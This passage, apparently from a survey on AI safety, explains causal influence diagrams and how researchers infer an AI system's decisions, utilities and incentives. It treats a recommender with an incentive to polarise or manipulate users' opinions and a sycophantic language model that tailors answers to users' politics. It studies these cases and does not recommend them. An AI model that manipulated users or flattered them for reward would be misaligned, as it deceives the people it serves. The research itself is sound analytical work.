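# Causal influence diagrams and the attribution of goals and intent to AI agents

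## Decisions, outcomes and utilities in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others measure what the agent values. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have used these diagrams to define words like "agent", "incentive" and "intention" precisely, and to work out from an AI system's behaviour what it was optimising for. The practical question behind this work is whether harm done by a system was its aim, a means to its aim, or a by-product.

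The system's output does not show whether an effect was a goal, a means or a by-product. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that picks posts for a user to get clicks. Suppose the user's political opinions harden. This could be a means to get clicks, if polarised users click more predictably and the algorithm picks polarising posts for that reason. It could be a by-product, if the user just likes political posts and the algorithm would have picked the same ones even if they had no effect on anyone's opinions. Or it could be the goal, if a propagandist built the algorithm to change minds. The log of posts could be identical in all three cases. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, makes the point with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. The outcome also depends on the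 drone's beliefs, since it will drop the pizza in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

The three algorithms differ in what each would have done if, for instance, posts had no effect on opinions. A causal model includes this information, which a log of actual behaviour leaves out.

### Causal models and interventions

The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable of interest, called endogenous, has a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and one background factor. These background factors, called exogenous variables, represent whatever the model leaves unexplained, and they have a probability distribution. In the version relevant here, the exogenous variables are independent of one another and the graph has no cycles. All the randomness comes from the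 exogenous variables, so once they have values (a "setting"), the functions determine every endogenous variable.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake sets off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. Suppose, for illustration, that burglars come on one night in a hundred, that earthquakes are equally frequent, and that the alarm never fails. Someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of a burglar at about one half. If a technician sets off the alarm to test it, the company still calls, but the chance of a burglar stays at one in a hundred.

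The technician has made an intervention. Formally, the intervention $do(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. Its effects follow the direction of the arrows, so intervening on the alarm can affect the call but not the burglar. A "soft" intervention replaces the function with a different function instead of a constant, for example by rewiring the alarm to ignore earthquakes.

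The same approach handles counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) sets out Pearl's method in three steps: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables, make the intervention, and recompute. For example, if a burglar set off the alarm last night and the company called, the model shows that the company would not have called if the same burglar had come but the alarm had been disconnected.

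### Adding an agent

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the late 1970s and early 1980s to help people choose under uncertainty. Shachter, in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, credits Miller, Merkhofer and Howard in 1976 and Howard and Matheson in 1981. The causal version dates from 1994, when Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, combined decision analysis with the new research on causal models. About 25 years later, AI researchers began using the diagrams to predict what trained systems would do.

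Heckerman and Shachter wanted a causal version of influence diagrams because an ordinary one can leave out a decision's effect on an outcome. When someone bets on a fair coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side they choose, so an ordinary influence diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet the bet affects the win, because if the coin lands heads, changing the bet changes the result. Heckerman and Shachter call a diagram causal only if each variable, once its parents' values are fixed, stays the same whatever the decisions are. The diagram without the arrow fails this test because the win has no parents in it but still varies with the bet.

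A causal influence diagram has three types of node:

- Chance nodes, usually drawn as circles, stand for facts and events.
- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for what the agent chooses.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, take real numbers as values, and their sum is the agent's payoff.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fitter. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system can measure only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link to the decision from step count but not from activity.

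The graph shows which variables can affect which others, but not the size or sign of the effects. Specifying those requires a structural causal influence model. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) introduced this model as a cross between an influence diagram and a structural causal model. It consists of the graph, a function for every variable except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The decisions have no functions because the agent supplies them through its policy. A policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to what it does, using a private source of randomness if needed. Adding a policy to the model produces an ordinary structural causal model, so everything above about interventions and counterfactuals still applies.

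Each policy also has an expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big],$$

the average total payoff when the agent follows $\pi$ and the exogenous variables vary according to their probabilities. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this score. Much of the work on incentives and intention allows the agent only one decision. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the one decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a long task, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

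Labelling a node "decision" or "utility" treats the system as something that chooses for the sake of a payoff, which goes further than recording causes. The 2019 paper connects this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up (the physical stance) and predicting it by crediting the thing with beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). A plain causal graph can express the physical stance, and an influence diagram can express the intentional stance. For calculators and compilers, Levine agrees with the old objection that software has no goals of its own, but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents.

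### The garage fire

An arson example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows how these parts fit together. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys his neighbour Alice's car, as he knew it would. For illustration, the version below makes the loss of the garage a separate variable and adds numbers. Neither change comes from the paper.

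The decision $D$ is 1 if Bob sets the fire and 0 if he does not. Three chance nodes record whether he loses the garage ($G$), whether the insurer pays ($I$) and whether the car burns ($C$). Bob's utility $U$ is 100 if the insurer pays, minus 60 if he loses the garage. The functions are

$$G = D, \qquad C = D, \qquad I = G, \qquad U = 100\,I - 60\,G.$$

Drawn as a graph, one arrow runs from the fire to the garage and another from the fire to the car. From the garage, an arrow runs to the insurance payment and another to Bob's utility, and a last arrow runs from the payment to his utility. No arrow leaves the car. There are no information links either, since Bob has nothing to observe before he decides, and nothing in the example is random. That leaves him two policies (ignoring the option of tossing a coin):

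| Policy | Garage lost | Insurer pays | Car destroyed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the fire | yes | yes | yes | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Do nothing | no | no | no | 0 |

Setting the fire is optimal. It also causes all three outcomes with equal certainty, so they can't be distinguished by causation alone. They differ in how they affect Bob's utility. He gains from the payment. He would rather keep the garage, but he gets the payment only if the garage is lost. The car doesn't affect his utility. Any definition of intention, like any criminal code, has to determine which of these outcomes Bob intended.

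The answers can only be as good as the choice of variables. "Garage lost", for example, could mean burnt to the ground or scorched badly enough for the insurer to pay. Decision analysts use what Heckerman and Shachter describe as a clarity test: a variable passes if a clairvoyant, who sees past, present and future, could say which value it has. Omitted variables matter as much. Without a node for the car, nobody could use the diagram to ask whether Bob meant to destroy it. According to MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, agency also depends on the choice of variables. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a model that contains only sprinkler and grass, though he may still be free to do things the model leaves out, such as walking around his garden.

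### The agent's model and the world as it is

Suppose that the insurer cancelled Bob's cover last week and the letter has not reached him. In reality, $I = 0$ whatever happens to the garage, so Bob loses 60 by setting the fire and gets nothing for it. Someone who judged him by that model alone might well conclude that he took the loss out of spite, to destroy his neighbour's car. But in the model Bob was acting on, the cover was still in force and the fire would gain him 40, so spite isn't needed to explain why he set it.

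This kind of diagram can be read as a subjective model, which describes how the agent believes the world works, or as an objective model, which describes how the world does work. Ward and colleagues call the subjective reading the standard one for judging intention, since what an agent intends depends on what it believes. They find the objective reading more useful when an observer tries to infer intentions by watching the agent act in the real world. Attribution requires the objective model to establish what the decision caused and the subjective model to establish what the agent intended it to achieve.

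An agent's subjective model can differ from the objective model, as in a case that philosophers have long discussed and that Ward and colleagues put into diagrams. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The uncle and the pedestrian are one person in the objective model but two people in Louis's subjective model. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

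The unread letter also shows why it matters whether an agent knows about an intervention. If the letter arrives in time, Bob calculates that the fire is now worth −60 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he leaves the garage standing. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if agents learn of it before they choose their policies, and "post-policy" if they do not. The distinction depends on what agents know when they decide, so the date on which the insurer cancelled is irrelevant. In one of their examples, a hiring system offers jobs to people based on whether they have a university degree. If a lottery for university places replaces the students' own choice, and the system has this information, a degree no longer indicates who works hard, and the system's best policy is to offer everyone a job.

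The subjective reading is as old as the causal diagrams. For Heckerman and Shachter, a diagram recorded the beliefs of one decision maker. Two people would draw different graphs if one thought that smoking causes lung cancer and the other thought that a gene causes both the cancer and the pleasure of smoking. Both graphs are "correct" as long as each person decides in line with their own. Later work on several agents has often left out such differences in belief. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) points out that the usual multi-agent influence diagram (the MAID of the title) assumes that all agents share correct beliefs about the world and about one another.

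Observers can ask a person what they believed, but they often have to infer an AI system's subjective model from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how far this inference can go. They take a system's model to be one that tracks its decisions, and make no claim about the system's internals. They also generously assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it.

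Even this is not enough. In their example a medical AI chooses between two treatments so as to maximise a health score of 0 or 1, and blood pressure also plays a part. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree exactly on how often each combination of blood pressure and score follows each treatment. Then they imagine patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Working through the equations gives these average scores:

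| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients as observed, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, true model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, rival model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the true model would give the new patients treatment 1, while one with the rival model would give them treatment 0 and get worse results. Both would have the same goal and the same flawless record, so an observer could not tell them apart from the record. An observer who saw the poor results and assumed that the system had the true model would attribute the wrong goal to it, as with Bob and the car. This is a reason to judge an agent's conduct against its own beliefs rather than the facts alone, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out to do.

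The record is sometimes more informative. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition under which a grounded system is certain to avoid some decision in the new environment, and an observer can in principle compute this condition from behaviour. It is easier to meet when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common. In the medical example, only two in five patients had the imposed blood pressure before the intervention, and neither treatment can be ruled out.

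## Telling an agent from other systems by experiment

So far, we have assumed that we know in advance which variable is the decision and which is the utility. This is safe enough for Bob and his garage. But the labels can be hard to get right for a machine-learning system with several interacting parts, and wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions about what the system will try to influence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find the labels by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

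A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water as well as a purpose-built plug would, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The underlying idea, that an agent acts for reasons, is Dennett's.

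An older formal definition, published by Orseau, McGill and Legg in 2018, relies on compression instead. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if an objective function allows a much shorter description of its behaviour than a plain list of what it does. They object that when a system has only two options, the plain list is already about as short as a description can be, so no objective could shorten it. They also object that compression depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock might pass. Testing for adaptation separates these cases, because even a system with two options can switch between them and the rock can't. But passive observation is no longer enough for this test, because somebody has to change how the world works and see what happens.

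### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

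A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways: it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. The total probability is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. The same sum gives the best choice when the ice or the cheese changes:

| | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
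|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese on the right only one time in ten | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Mouse slips three times in four | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In an ordinary causal influence diagram, the probabilities 0.75 and 0.9 are part of the functions and have no nodes. Kenton and colleagues represent them by giving each ordinary variable $V$ a mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which stands for how $V$ depends on its causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is the odds on where the cheese is, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Mechanism variables can also have arrows between them. In this example, arrows run from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because a mouse that learns of a change in either will choose differently. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones. The mouse's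 choice affects its position, but the way position depends on choice affects the mouse's decision rule.

The mouse has to be able to learn of the change. Suppose an experimenter puts it in the same three squares repeatedly, and it can learn only from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter alters the ice in every round and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To intervene on an ordinary variable, the experimenter picks the mouse up and moves it in a single later round, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt. These are pre-policy and post-policy interventions, respectively.

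### From responses to labels

The procedure starts from the results of such interventions and ends with a labelled diagram:

1. Take two variables, ordinary or mechanism. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the two, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. Take each arrow between mechanisms, say from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$. Cut $W$ off from its effects by making the variables that depend on it ignore their causes. If $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
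3. Restore those links and cut $V$ off from its own effects. If $\tilde V$ now stops responding to $\tilde W$, then $V$ was adapting for the sake of something it brings about. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks a terminal edge.
4. Wherever a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, label $W$ a utility and $V$ a decision. Label everything else a chance node. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

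The cuts in steps 2 and 3 are themselves changes to mechanisms, so the agent can take them into account.

For the mouse, step 1 finds both arrows into $\tilde D$. The arrow from $\tilde U$ survives step 2 because nothing in the diagram depends on $U$, so there is nothing to cut. In step 3 the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to react to the odds on the cheese, and the response disappears, as it should for a terminal edge. The arrow from $\tilde X$ fails step 2, because once getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the slipperiness of the ice doesn't affect the best choice. The procedure therefore labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility, and leaves $X$ as a chance node, since position is useful to the mouse only as a means. For the rock, step 1 finds no arrow into the mechanism that sets its size, so the procedure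 identifies no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram exactly if five assumptions hold:

- Decisions and utilities form separate clusters, one for each agent. Each agent has at least one of both, its decisions affect its own utilities, and it shares no utility with another agent.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
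- An agent with several equally good policies breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

According to the paper, the first assumption is the problematic one. It fails in an "assistance game", where a robot helps a human who has the same utility, but can't observe the human's preferences directly. The procedure then merges the human and robot into a single agent. The assumption also fails when each of two agents can affect only the other's payoff, like neighbours who can do favours for each other but not for themselves. In this case the procedure can miss an agent and label its decision and utility as chance variables.

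Kenton and colleagues describe the other assumptions as more benign, which seems generous for trained systems. A network that learns slowly, or gets stuck on a mediocre policy, may not respond to a change that matters, and the experimenter will miss an agent. If training ends at a different but equally good policy each time, the third assumption fails, and the experimenter may see the policy change when the intervention gave it no reason to. The fifth assumption is realistic in a simulator, where a programmer can rewrite any function, but not for something like the firm's customers. Under less ideal conditions, a weaker guarantee holds: the procedure still finds a decision if the diagram includes its utility (or a means to it), if experimenters can change mechanisms enough to alter the best policy, and if the agent can respond, but it may also produce false positives.

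### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning generally aren't agents on their own. Once developers freeze the network's weights, the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is the agent. They admit that this can seem inconvenient but consider it an insight into how simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

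This verdict is less odd than it looks when the question is about harm. Watching a frozen recommender won't show whether it picks polarising posts because of their effect on users' opinions. One way to test this is to retrain it in a simulation where polarised users click no more than anyone else. If the new version stops picking those posts, that would suggest the original picked them because of that effect. Such an experiment would be very expensive for a large model.

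*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines an agent without referring to how it was created. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting over time with incomplete information.) Under this definition, it must be possible to interpret a machine's internal states consistently as beliefs. The beliefs must change with each input exactly as probability theory requires, and the machine's outputs must be optimal given those beliefs and some goal. A frozen controller could pass, and the test requires no retraining. The machine's beliefs may be false, as Bob's were about his insurance, so long as they are consistent. But the test requires full knowledge of the machine's inner workings, and it excludes any system that updates its beliefs only approximately. Biehl and Virgo present the definition as one example and don't claim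 that it covers all agents.

A less drastic way to handle the thermostat is to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up to *Discovering Agents*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person adapts to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may adapt over many generations by growing warmer fur. Experimenters could therefore change mechanisms over different timescales and record how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. Tom Everitt, a co-author of both works, proposed the related term "proper agents" in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. The term covers systems that are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt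 to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably wouldn't.

### Language models that adapt in context

A deployed language model usually has frozen weights too, but its behavior depends heavily on the text it is given. If told that the heater now cools the room, it may immediately recommend a different setting, without retraining. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them in words what has changed. An experimenter can do the same with a language model.

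*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a graded notion, "functional agency". A system has functional agency if it can act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper ranks adaptation in three levels, all above the thermostat, which doesn't adapt. A language model adapts contextually, by using the conversation so far, without changing its parameters. Some robotic grippers adapt parametrically, by updating their policy after success or failure. Humans adapt reflectively and can switch to another strategy.

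It seems more useful to ask whether the model's behaviour changes in the right way when the consequences of its actions change than to ask whether its policy changes. One could object that the policy never changes, because the model's weights fix a single mapping from text to output and a new sentence in the prompt is just a new observation. But the same argument would apply to humans if a lifetime of experience counted as one long observation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on whether models adapt their behaviour in this way have had mixed results.

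Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave language models a numerical score after each response, then prompted them again with all their earlier responses and scores. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own responses. They concluded that language models can do reinforcement learning within the prompt. If so, a deployed model could adapt to the consequences of its actions without further training.

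The improvement could have another source. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using a similar set-up with six models and four benchmarks. They found that flipping, randomising or removing the scores left the improvement almost unchanged, even when they prompted the models to reason about rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts worked as well as real ones. An agent learning from the scores should have got worse, or at least stopped improving, when the scores were flipped. Improvement in context is therefore weak evidence of agency unless the experimenter also changes what counts as success. However, Kwon and colleagues tested bare records of attempts and scores, and a model might respond much better to a plain statement of what its actions will do.

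Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to that. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or various public policies, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings were coherent, predicting about 94% of choices that had played no part in the fitting. Then each model did a writing task (an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation) as an entry in a competition. The prompts promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Only that outcome differed between the two prompts in a pair, and a panel of other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise. Further comparisons checked whether anything in the prompt could change the quality:

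| Comparison | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort, against no such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds something harmful, against no stated consequence | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were able to write better, since urging them on improved their writing in 25 of the 28. By the causal test, the outcomes they ranked high don't qualify as utilities for this behaviour, because changing what success led to didn't change how well they wrote.

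Harmful outcomes are an exception, as the models did worse work when success would fund something bad. This could be real sensitivity to consequences or a habit from training, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The result for preferred outcomes is also ambiguous. The causal test requires that the system can take in the change, and a model that treats a sponsor's promise as fiction would write equally well for any cause.

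Evidence from navigation tasks is somewhat more favourable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model agent in grid worlds similar to the mouse's. The agent's behaviour varied with the task's difficulty and held up when irrelevant features of the environment changed, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task also biased it.

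These results show that language models, unlike the thermostat, can adapt without retraining, so an experimenter can test the deployed system directly. Whether a model passes seems to depend on which consequence the experimenter changes and how the model learns of the change. A pass or failure on one task is poor evidence of how the model will do on another.

### Which variables an agent has an incentive to control

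Once the decisions and utilities are in place, the diagram can help predict what an agent will try to influence. An early approach was to identify the variables the agent would benefit from setting if it could. Carey and colleagues objected that this includes outcomes the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but knowing this does little to help predict how it will play.

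Everitt and colleagues therefore defined the instrumental control incentive, which covers only effects that the agent's decision can have. Let $\mathcal U$ be the agent's total utility, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what it observes before deciding, and $X_d$ the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

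$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its optimal policy. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if $X$ behaved as though the decision had been $d$, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. If the two differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its expected utility.

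Bob's garage shows how this works. His best policy is to set the fire, which gives him 40. Now take the three outcomes in turn and imagine that each behaves as if he had left the matches at home:

- If the garage survives, the insurer pays nothing and Bob has lost nothing, so his utility is 0.
- If the garage burns but the payment doesn't arrive, his utility is −60.
- If Alice's car survives, his utility is still 40.

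The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the garage and the payment, but not on the car. The definition leaves out side effects like the car even when every optimal policy causes them.

An incentive of this kind does not imply an intention. Suppose the smoke makes Bob cough, which reduces the fire's value to him from 40 to 35. The cough also counts as an incentive under the definition because it changes the value he gets, but nobody would think he lit the fire in order to cough.

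Another version of the test needs no numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. "Admits" means that some choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive. If the diagram is right and has no such path, designers can rule out the incentive before they build anything. The path criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

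### Two diagrams that mislead

Everitt and colleagues used the criterion to redesign the recommender that picks posts to get clicks. In the original diagram, a path leads from the choice of posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. In the redesign, the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which the posts can't affect. No path now leads from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, so under the criterion, the system has no incentive to manipulate the user.

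Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Suppose that angry posts make people angrier and angry people click more. If developers train the click model on logs of past behaviour, its predictions for angry posts will include clicks that people made because earlier posts had angered them. A recommender that maximises predicted clicks will then favour angry posts, much as the original one did.

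This connection appears among the mechanisms but not in the ordinary diagram. If users' opinions responded differently to posts, the logs would change, and training would produce different predictions and a different policy. An arrow therefore leads from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for the reward, and another leads from there to the recommender's policy. Because the system adapts to how posts change opinions, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it may be influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way.

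The 2021 paper had anticipated the practical problem, warning that the model must predict whether the original user would click and suggesting training it on posts that users see one at a time. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had something like this in mind, but they object that the same diagram fits both the safe system and the unsafe one, so nobody can certify the design from the diagram alone. They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes.

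In the second case, the diagram leaves an agent out. In actor-critic learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. Training gives the actor a utility equal to the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is that estimate and $R$ is the actual reward, so it increases as the estimate gets closer to the reward.

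An actor-critic system works to get reward by changing the state of the world, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a diagram with only the critic as an agent fails to show this. Such a diagram can seem reasonable because the actor just follows the critic's advice. However, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the criterion finds no incentive to influence either.

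The experimental procedure finds the missing agent. It labels both the critic's estimates and the actor's action as decisions, with different utilities. It also shows that if actions start to affect the state differently, the critic's best estimates change, but the actor's best rule stays the same unless the critic's estimates change.

Correcting the labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because Everitt and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive for diagrams with one agent, and this diagram has two. Kenton and colleagues left a version for several agents to future work. They suggest using a coarser diagram that leaves out the advice and treats the actor and critic as one agent, which chooses the action and gets the reward. In that diagram, both the state and the reward meet the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, as they should.

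### Who chooses the variables

Whether the actor-critic system contains one agent or two thus depends on how much detail the diagram includes. The level of detail also affects which variable is labelled the decision and which the utility. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer that a factory makes from it, and the accuracy of the readings. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only accuracy, the thermometer becomes the utility. All three diagrams are fair descriptions of a designer who wants a thermometer that works.

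Ryan Carey, who had worked on the incentive papers, raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on zac_kenton's post. The definition works well once somebody has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but for a physical system, somebody first has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of an action's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because of a represented desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the point formally. Essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

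Everitt replied that when the same situation occurs many times, as with the mouse, the rules that carry over between rounds are the mechanisms and the events within a round are the ordinary variables. This works well for software, which people can usually run as often as they like, but poorly for events that happen once. Everitt also said that the reflex and the ant would be different if the species had evolved in a different world, so their agency comes from evolution, as the thermostat's comes from its designers. This criterion seems too broad, because a tortoise's shell would also be different if tortoises had evolved among different predators, and few people would call the shell a decision.

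In the thread, Zachary Kenton guessed that the computation the procedure needs would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow that way, but the algorithm as written also goes through every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kenton suggested merging variables if the procedure needed too much computation, and expected that this would rarely change whether it found any agents, though it could change how many. Kenton had no results to support this, and the paper acknowledges that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds agents. Everitt considered practical algorithms almost irrelevant because he thought the main value of the work was to clarify the concepts.

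Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the dependence on modelling choices much further. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these depends on an arbitrary choice by the observer:

- The boundary around a person with a stick may include the stick or not.
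- Whether something is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, a point they take from Kenton and colleagues.
- Any system has some goal on a loose enough reading. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees.
- A fixed policy adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the same input always produces the same output and only a change in that relation would count. The disagreement over frozen language models has this form.

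*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this conclusion because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead proposes ranking systems by how they process information and reserving agency for the highest of three classes.

The objection is weaker against the causal test than against the general claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. Likewise, once people agree on the variables and on how long a system has to adapt, they can determine by experiment whether it does. The broken thermostat fails this test even though an observer can credit it with the goal of 20 degrees, because it will go on setting 20 degrees whatever that does to the room.

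Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. For a question about a particular harm, many frames are unsuitable from the start, such as a diagram of Bob's fire that leaves out Alice's car.

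## Which goal the behaviour supports

Experiments on mechanisms can show which variable a system is optimising, but not which values of that variable it prefers or how strongly. To find out, an observer has to start from the diagram and the policy and look for a utility function that would make this policy the best one. This is the reverse of planning, which works out the best policy from a utility function. Machine-learning researchers call the reverse problem inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000.

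An agent's behaviour rarely fits only one goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a sycophantic language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward, and the answers fit both.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In this field, utility usually arrives as a reward at each step, and the agent maximises the total. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour may not determine the rewards:

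- If every state gives the same reward, every policy is optimal. A constant reward therefore explains any behaviour at all.
- Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- Two rewards that differ in substance may favour the same policy in the environment where the observer is watching, and different policies elsewhere.

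Rescaling the reward is harmless because it only changes the units. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, but an observer can set it aside by assuming that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

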